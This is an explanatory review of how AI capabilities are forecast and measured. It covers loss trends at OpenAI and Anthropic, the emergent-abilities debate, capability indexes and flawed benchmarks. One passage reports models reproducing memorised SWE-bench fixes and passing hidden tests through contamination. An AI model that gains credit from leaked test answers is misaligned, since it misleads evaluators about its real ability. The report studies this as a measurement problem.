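METR, a research group that tests AI models and studies their risks, soon noticed that the loss had begun to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast, after a break in February 2026. The improvement from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. If the later rate continued, OpenAI would move from 0.76 into Pachocki's next range in about five months.

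The factor of seven is uncertain. It depends on how one fits the lines, and METR's range is about four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz reports a worry that the series may not account for the change OpenAI made with GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. The set of held-out code is also small, as OpenAI admits, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

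Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would improve their predictions of code without making them better at much else. In the open models that Vladimir Ivanov studied in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, however, the losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture rise and fall closely together, which counts against this objection. That is reassuring about the general method, though Ivanov could not run OpenAI's models.

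Even if the fall is real, its cause may be fairly ordinary. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the earlier slope of 0.022 a year averages a sharp drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with a long flat stretch after it. In gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that OpenAI was widely known to have struggled to scale up pretraining during that stretch. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model of about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of improvements and used computing power that was already available. A company catching up in this way will improve quickly for a while and may then slow down.

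Anthropic's losses fit this explanation reasonably well. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling while OpenAI's were flat. The two companies use different test material, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

The episode also shows a limit to the claim that loss is predictable. A scaling law relates loss to resources, not to dates. A builder who knows the size of its next training run can forecast the loss, but an outsider who wants to know next year's loss also has to guess how much the company will spend, whether its research will succeed and when it will train. OpenAI has published its chart only with dates on the horizontal axis. Raschka would like to see it with computing power there instead, which would show whether the models of 2026 continued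 an earlier trend or started a new one.

More seriously, capability did not start improving faster when the loss did. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models may differ in how well they use many tokens of output, for instance to work through a problem before answering. Benchmarks let a model write as much as it needs, so progress in this skill can raise its scores while the loss stays the same. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and such notes get less review than its reports.

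### Similar losses, different capabilities

Kaplan replied to Pachocki in December 2026 with figures that support this idea. The clearest comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The Rupture Brief reports that both have a loss near 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's own capability index and o1 scores 142.5. The difference came from the reinforcement learning after pretraining that made o1 OpenAI's first public reasoning model. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself accepts that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

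Loss predicts capability just as poorly for other pairs in Kaplan's data. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives nearly equal losses for three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, whose capability scores were 130, 133 and 140. It also gives a case in which ranking two models by loss would put the weaker one first. GPT-4.5, a very large model, had a loss of about 0.876, well below o3's 0.902, but its capability score was 137, compared with 149 for o3.

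These comparisons also complicate Pachocki's list, which gives the loss at which each capability appeared, because some of those capabilities needed more than a low loss. The models that solved open problems at a loss of 0.76 also benefited from several years of progress in reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had reached 0.76 in 2023, with that year's post-training methods, the model might have predicted code remarkably well but been unable to finish a proof.

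Ivanov tried to measure how much capability grows when the loss stays the same. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula of this kind:

ECI score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The constant c is how many points the score rises each year among models with equal loss. Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences in how builders split text into tokens. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, and he found that c was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Ivanov therefore estimates that capability at a fixed loss grows 52% as fast as the open frontier (interval 35% to 75%).

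The sample is small, and the release date is a proxy for every improvement that came with time, including better post-training data and longer reasoning. Ivanov left out one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on his machine. The estimate could change more when he used only one company's models, but 52% was within the margin of error of every variant he tried. He is unsure whether the result applies to the strongest closed models. Still, like Kaplan's examples, the result indicates that loss could not measure a large share of recent progress.

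The timing of improvements is also hard to foresee. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread its author still adds to, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's ECI scores over time. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both jumps. OpenAI's loss was almost flat when its capabilities accelerated, and the indexes showed no matching change when its loss began to fall sharply in 2026.

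### Loss as a warning sign

Ganguli and colleagues attributed the uncertainty to the step from loss to capability, because a builder who knows a model's average loss still has to guess its specific capabilities. The figures from 2026 point to another source of uncertainty, post-training, which has little to do with loss. Two companies with equally good base models may end up with very different products depending on how they train them afterwards, and no published formula for post-training is as well established as the scaling laws for pretraining.

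Overall progress is still predictable. Ivanov's formula fits well with only two inputs, which suggests that even the gains from post-training are fairly regular when added up across many models and benchmarks. A forecaster could use the loss and the date to make a sensible guess at a model's total score. But an ECI score is an average, so the forecaster, much like the builder of 2022, would have a good estimate of general ability and little idea whether the next model will be unusually good at, say, breaking into computer networks.

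Loss has also become a less reliable measure of capability, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants an early warning. Suppose that in 2024 a safety team at OpenAI had decided to run its most demanding tests on any model whose loss was at least 0.02 below GPT-4o's. The rule would have flagged GPT-4.5 but missed o1 and o3, which had higher losses than GPT-4.5 and turned out to be more capable. A smaller margin would not have helped, because o1's loss was about the same as GPT-4o's.

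A low loss makes strong capabilities more likely, so it is still a good reason to test a model carefully. A model whose loss is similar to that of earlier models also needs testing. The base model's loss is fixed once pretraining ends, so it cannot reflect what the builder adds afterwards.

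## The view that better measurement would remove most surprises

Wei and colleagues, describing what they called emergent abilities, reported that test scores sometimes jump as models grow. Some researchers accept this but doubt that anything sudden happens in the models. They think testers scored answers too crudely to see a skill developing, and that builders have neglected methods that could have forecast it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

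### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a test gives a point only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of scoring the point is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Average number of wrong symbols | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
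| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

As p rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the model goes from two errors per answer to almost none, while its score goes from poor to excellent. Small models also look worse than they are. A model with p at 0.50 gives a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on GPT-3 models of four sizes by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only perfect answers counted, scores on longer answers rose abruptly with model size. The researchers then counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each of the same outputs. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. On a larger set of questions, even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than they would have by chance.

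Multiple-choice tests have a threshold too. If a model raises its probability for the right one of two options from 0.49 to 0.51, its mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and that probability, moves only from 0.26 to 0.24. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps on several multiple-choice tasks, and the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score.

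"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports that over 92% of the emergent abilities found on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, multiple-choice marks and exact matching. These are also two of the most common ways to mark a language test, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A more persuasive result is that the researchers could create a jump on purpose. They trained image-recognition networks whose accuracy improved steadily with size, then gave credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly, and got the same abrupt curve.

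The argument fits the GPT-3 addition scores, which rose from under 1% to 8% to 80% as the models grew. If an answer has three digits, those scores correspond to per-digit accuracy of about 22%, 43% and 93%. A forecaster who had seen per-digit accuracy rise from 22% to 43% would have expected much more from the largest model than one who had seen only the first two overall scores.

The leap in Firefox exploits between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview may be partly of this kind, since an exploit usually fails if any of its steps fails. If an exploit took ten steps, a model that got each step right 63% of the time would succeed in about 1% of attempts, and one that got each step right 96% of the time would succeed in about two-thirds.

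### Jumps that matter, and jumps that remain

A jump can matter even if its cause is gradual. A bank account number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless, and a program with one wrong line may not run. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that people care about the all-or-nothing result in many practical and policy settings. For example, someone worried about Firefox exploits wants to know when the whole exploit will work.

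The mirage argument is therefore more useful as advice to forecasters than as reassurance. A builder can measure p in small models, extrapolate it, and estimate when complete answers will become common. The estimate is rough because errors are not independent. In a sum, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim only that some reported emergent abilities came from the researchers' choice of score, not that large models cannot have such abilities.

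Other jumps remain when researchers use a finer score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability that models gave to the right option and then the Brier score. Both measures showed the same kind of loss threshold as ordinary accuracy. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. According to a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have also seen sharp changes during training in the loss on single examples and in networks' internal workings.

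*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, explains that when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the runs can fall into two groups, one with a given skill and one without. Average performance across many runs may then rise gradually with model size even though no single run shows that gradual rise. A forecaster could at best give the probability that the next run will have the skill.

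Multiple-choice scores are also hard to extrapolate because they depend on how a model spreads its probability over the wrong options, as well as on the probability it gives the right one. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% is marked correct if the three wrong options have 20% each, but not if one of them has 45%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the need to predict this spread as the main obstacle.

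A finer score also helps only if someone knows what to measure. Scoring each digit is an obvious choice for a sum, but the equivalent for managing a project or persuading a stranger is much less clear.

### The forecast of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI used a finer score to make the best-known forecast of a capability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems in Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, the company took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged over a group of problems, and fitted a power law:

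−(average of ln pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are constants that OpenAI estimated from smaller models. Suppose the left-hand side is 3.0 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in computing power. The typical pass rate then rises from 5% to 22%, then 47%, then 69%. A forecaster can extend this series despite its uneven steps, because the logarithms of the pass rates halve each time.

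The smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information from before the training began. It divided the problems into six groups by difficulty and published a chart for the third-easiest, where the forecast was very accurate. It reports that the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

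This was a success, but OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems. The formula needs a pass rate above zero, so it works only for problems that every smaller model can solve at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore covered only skills that the small models already had in a weak form, and could not have covered the case that worries people most, a skill that none of them showed.

The same report gives an example of a misleading trend. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking from the odds the person faced, regardless of whether the person won. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

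OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and that it hoped others would do the same. But Pachocki's November 2026 forecast that new capabilities would appear at a lower loss did not include any specific ones, so nobody will be able to score it.

### Fine-tuning small models

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast skills that small models do not show. They fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further on examples of one task, and found that the skill then appeared at a higher loss, and so in weaker models. The more examples they used, the higher the loss at which it appeared. They used this trend to make their forecasts. If a skill appears at one loss with thousands of examples and at a somewhat lower loss with hundreds, one can extend the curve to estimate the loss at which it would appear with only the handful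 of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with partly trained versions available. Versions with 3 billion weights did little better than guessing on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. Versions with 7 and 13 billion weights eventually did better. Using only the smallest models, the researchers predicted to within 0.1 the loss at which each skill would appear. The models they used for these predictions had been trained with about a quarter of the computing power needed for the skill to appear on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two benchmarks.

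That is a short warning, and the margin of error is wide in comparison. Under the 2020 scaling law, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes nearly three times as much computing power. A prediction could therefore count as a success and still be off by about as much as the warning it gave, although most errors were well below the limit. The larger models also already existed, so the researchers were predicting results that anyone could look up.

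Snell and colleagues made one forecast they could not check, because it was about a model that did not exist. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion weights, solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult coding benchmark. The researchers estimated that a larger version trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

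The method also needs training examples for the skill. These are easy to find for school mathematics but may be scarce for a complicated skill that no model has yet shown. The researchers do not know why fine-tuning has this effect. It may speed up a change that would have come with more pretraining, or it may bring out an ability the model already has.

### Predicting difficult tests from ordinary ones

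Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A single factor, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three factors together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the main factor rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power.

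The researchers used these three factors to predict scores on harder tasks. For each task, they fitted an S-shaped curve to weaker models and checked it against stronger ones. Several of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, followed the curves closely. Ruan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies saw jumps partly because they tested too few models. A steep but smooth curve looks like a step when only five models are spread over a huge range of sizes.

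They had adjusted some settings after seeing the data. For instance, they fitted the arithmetic curves using only weaker models, because too many of the stronger ones already had near-perfect scores. Their later test is therefore better evidence. They published the fitted formulas in May 2024, then applied them in September to 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, and the predictions were accurate.

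However, the formulas can predict a new model's score on the difficult tests only after someone has run it on the ordinary ones. The method can spare a builder a long and expensive test, but the builder cannot use it before training to predict what a model will do. Ruan and colleagues say that it does not carry over directly to pretraining. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for agents from those of weaker models, but GPT-4's scores were already known.

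### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also relies on the fact that benchmark scores tend to rise together. It addresses a practical problem: old benchmarks become too easy, new ones are too difficult for old models, and few models have taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers:

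score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. If α is 1, a model should score 27% when its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when it is one unit above, and 95% when it is three units above.

C, D and α are all unknown at the start, so a computer program adjusts them together until the formula's scores match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. This is enough as long as the sets of benchmarks used for different models overlap. If model X outscores model Y on one benchmark and Y outscores Z on another, the program can place X above Z even though no benchmark tested both.

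Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change how well the formula fits, so the scale's zero is arbitrary. The size of its unit is arbitrary too. Epoch AI sets both for its published scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. Its *FAQ* says that a score means nothing by itself but that comparisons between scores are meaningful. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

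Critics object to that last claim. Kilograms have a natural meaning, because two five-kilogram bags balance one ten-kilogram bag. There is no such check for capability, so the curve in the formula decides which steps count as equal. Suppose three successive models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. One could replace every capability and difficulty with its exponential and change the formula to match:

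score = C^α / (C^α + D^α)

On the new scale, the three models have capabilities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so progress appears to accelerate sharply. The new formula still predicts the same score as the old one for every model on every test, so no benchmark result could show which scale is right.

Two popular charts of AI progress may describe the same progress, though it looks steady on one and explosive on the other. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. According to Ho and colleagues, the capability of the best models rose in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, while the corresponding time horizon multiplied by about 7.6 each year.

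Test designers usually aim for a difficulty that separates current models, so the tests change along with the models. The formula can allow for this only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. If they do not, a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

Rankings of models are safer to rely on, because stretching the scale does not change their order. A sudden doubling in the rate of improvement would also still show up after any smooth stretching, though it might come from new tests. Gradual acceleration is much harder to establish.

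Ho and colleagues admit that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability score predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that includes images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores each model on four abilities instead of one, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI.

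Ho and colleagues used the index to forecast a capability score of about 4.4 in October 2028 by extending their trend, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They convert the forecast to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Anyone can check the forecast when the date comes, but the researchers concede that it is hard to say which tasks a given rise in the index would make possible.

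### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start by rating what tasks demand. They wrote 18 scales, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, fields of knowledge such as natural science, and features such as the length of a task. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with examples for every level. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved may need level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in mathematics.

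A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 AI models and estimated each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the model is only at level 2.

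This method can explain some misleading scores. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that is marked correct only if all ten answers are right. The exercise requires no more mathematical ability than a single addition. It is harder because it is longer, and a tester who records that difficulty on the scale for length will not conclude from a low score that the model cannot add. The researchers also found that one civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning requires a good deal of several other abilities.

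The researchers trained a simple program to estimate, from a question's ratings, the chance that a particular model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 50%. The program scored 84% on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on tasks it had not seen, and 75% on entire benchmarks it had not seen. Using only the model's average score would do no better than guessing, because every question would get the same estimate.

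The drop to 75% came mainly from reasoning models. The questions were also too easy to show the limits of the strongest models, which still answered some of the questions at the highest level. The program was predicting answers that the models had already given, even on a benchmark that the researchers had set aside and the program had not seen.

Unlike ECI scores, these ability scores do not change when other models join the comparison. This answers part of the objection about scales, though the researchers still decided how far apart the levels are. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to choose a small set of questions that can stand in for a large benchmark, which makes it cheaper to test an existing model. To forecast a future model, a builder would first have to predict its abilities on all the scales.

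### Predictions made before the result is known

Two of these methods have predicted results before anyone had them. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding score before training had finished, and Ruan and colleagues published formulas that worked on models released later. Only OpenAI made its forecast without any test results from the finished model, and that forecast covered one benchmark with the hardest problems removed. These results are good evidence that builders can forecast some skills once smaller models show signs of them, but they don't show that better measurement would remove most surprises.

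A convincing record would contain many such forecasts. Before training a model, a builder would publish a list of named tasks, including some at which every smaller model scores zero. For each task, it would state how it will mark the answers, which tools and how much computing time the model may use, and the range it expects the score to fall in. It would make separate forecasts for the base model and the finished system, because post-training can change the result so much. A company that wanted to keep its plans secret could leave the list with an outside body until release.

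After training, someone would run every test and publish the failures along with the successes. If the builder had given 50 ranges and was 80% confident in each, about 40 should contain the result. The forecasts should also do better than a simple rule, such as assuming each score will continue its recent trend. It would help if outsiders chose some of the tasks, since a builder could otherwise fill the list with skills it already knew how to predict.

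Even a builder with an excellent forecasting record would have predicted only the skills on its list. That list might well have left out a skill like recommending films, which surprised Anthropic's researchers.

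## The view that AI systems look more capable than they are

A builder can forecast a test score correctly and still misjudge the model, because the score may not accurately reflect what the model can do. Many researchers think that when test scores and everyday impressions are wrong, they usually make AI look more capable than it is.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a recent version of this argument in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). She accepts that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. But in her view, it is a mistake to assume that such a system also has the other abilities that a person with these achievements would have.

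Fluent language encourages people to overestimate AI systems. When a person explains a contract clearly, a listener can reasonably assume that the person understands it and could notice a missing clause. Builders train a chatbot first of all to produce plausible text, so its clarity is weaker evidence of other abilities. Mitchell thinks people see chatbots as intelligent agents partly because of the chatbots' fluency, their use of the word "I", and the name "artificial intelligence". Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, preferred the name "complex information processing".

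One can accept much of this without deciding whether AI understands anything. If a model has summarised a hundred contracts correctly, an employer may not care what went on inside it, but needs to know whether the next summary will be as good and whether the model can also draft contracts. Benchmarks ought to help answer these questions, but their scores can be too high for reasons that have little to do with ability.

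### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain a test's questions or close copies of them. The model may then answer from memory and score higher than it would on new questions of the same kind. Builders train on much of the public internet, so any published test is at risk.

One way to detect contamination is to compare a model's scores on old and new questions. Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports a similar pattern in an American mathematics contest. Models did worse on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, although human contestants did better in 2025. The researchers suggest that some of the older problems may have been in the training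 data.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI published it in 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before a human programmer fixed it. It succeeds only if its changes to the code pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

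OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the problems: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem from its identification number alone, and also gave the correct line numbers. The models had clearly been trained on some of the problems, but these results do not show how many points that added to their scores.

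The same audit also found flaws that make models look less capable than they are. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Experienced programmers judged that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws, most of which caused the tests to reject correct solutions. In one case the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix under another name would fail. These 138 problems were not a random sample, and the other 362 probably have fewer flaws. Even so, a model that failed the 82 flawed problems and solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

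Unfair tests also increase the advantage a model gets from contamination, because a model that has memorized the required name can pass where a better programmer would fail. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not call for. The model's written reasoning included roughly which later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

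OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some tests again rejected good solutions, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers named these weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks. Readers could not tell from the score alone whether the strict tests or the weak ones had affected it more.

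### Tests that measure something else

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. Mitchell describes a neural network from 2018 that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training images. The network was therefore more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler, so its score partly measured how well it could detect rulers.

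Apple researchers added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems from a popular benchmark, and all the models they tested did substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The total is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. The original scores therefore partly measured how well the models handled problems in a familiar form.

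In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how common such weaknesses are. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks' creators defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of creators offered evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did.

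"Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks" reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model answers 72 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 68. Two equally good models would often differ by that much through luck, but a reader who sees only the two scores will probably conclude that the first model is better.

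Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, though some later tests use real paid work. This is the review's strongest support for the view that tests make AI look more capable than it is, because exam questions, unlike most real work, usually come with all the necessary information and a single right answer. Exam questions can also be easy in ways that nobody notices. Bean and colleagues point out that contests without calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score on one is a poor guide to how a model will handle larger numbers.

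The review is good evidence that benchmark scores are uncertain, but weaker evidence that they are too high. It did not measure how far any score was wrong, and some of the faults it found would make models look worse. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks required strict answer formats, so a model could solve a problem and still lose the point for putting the answer in the wrong form. The reviewers also had to use judgement, and when two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

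### Inferences from one answer to the next

Users also test chatbots informally, by asking a few questions and deciding from the answers what else to trust them with. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make these inferences.

They use an imaginary example to explain how a better model can give worse results in practice. One model can answer only arithmetic questions. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user may correctly trust the first model only with arithmetic and get no wrong answers. The same user may conclude that the second model can do all mathematics. If the user then asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

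In the study itself, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks, and trained a program to predict when people would change their minds. They used the program to estimate what people would expect of eight real models, and compared those expectations with the models' answers. If b is the probability that a person gives to a correct answer, each expectation scores:

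b, if the model is right

α × (1 − b), if the model is wrong

The researchers averaged the scores and put them on a scale from 0 to 1. The number α sets how much mistakes matter. A value of 1 suits someone who will use the model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, and a value of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure it is right.

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, when α was 1, but the worst, 0.379, when α was 99. The others scored between 0.381 and 0.392 at that setting, where the score mostly reflects how much people distrust a model on the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than the smaller models, but people were slightly less likely to expect the ones it made.

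The difference between best and worst was only about one point in a hundred, and it is based on a program's estimate of people's beliefs about models that are now old. So the study is better evidence that the problem can occur than that it is large. It also suggests that the problem may occur because people learn more from a model's mistakes than from its right answers, and a strong model makes fewer mistakes. The program predicted that people would change their minds in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and in 32% after a right one.

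### Why the weaknesses fall in unexpected places

Users could avoid a model's weaknesses if they knew where to expect them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that some weaknesses are predictable from how language models are trained. Because a model first learns to predict internet text, it should do better at tasks that are common in that text. It should also do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task.

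They tested this with a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A person would find a shift of 12 no harder to decode than a shift of 13, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded one message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it decoded the same message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

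The content of the message mattered too. GPT-4 got 51% of messages right when the hidden words formed a likely sequence and 13% when they did not. In another test, it correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

People tend to find a task hard if it has many steps or needs specialist knowledge. For a model, the difficulty also depends on how much similar text was in its training data, which users cannot see. This helps to explain why AI capabilities are uneven. A contest problem that resembles thousands of solved ones may be easier for a model than an odd request that a child could carry out.

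Familiar text can also pull a model towards the wrong answer. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on an injured boy because he is the surgeon's son, but the boy's father is elsewhere. The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. According to *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, models in 2025 often gave the trick answer even when the riddle had been changed to have a plain one. The page also lists models' trouble reading clock faces and KataGo's failure to recognise rings of stones. Yudkowsky and Soares find present systems shallow but still think advanced AI could kill everyone.

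In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities "strange intelligence" and reject the idea that intelligence lies along a single line.

### The reversal curse

A model may learn a fact in one order and fail to recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Pfeiffer's son. They asked it about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. When they used those same pairs to ask for the parent's famous child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question.

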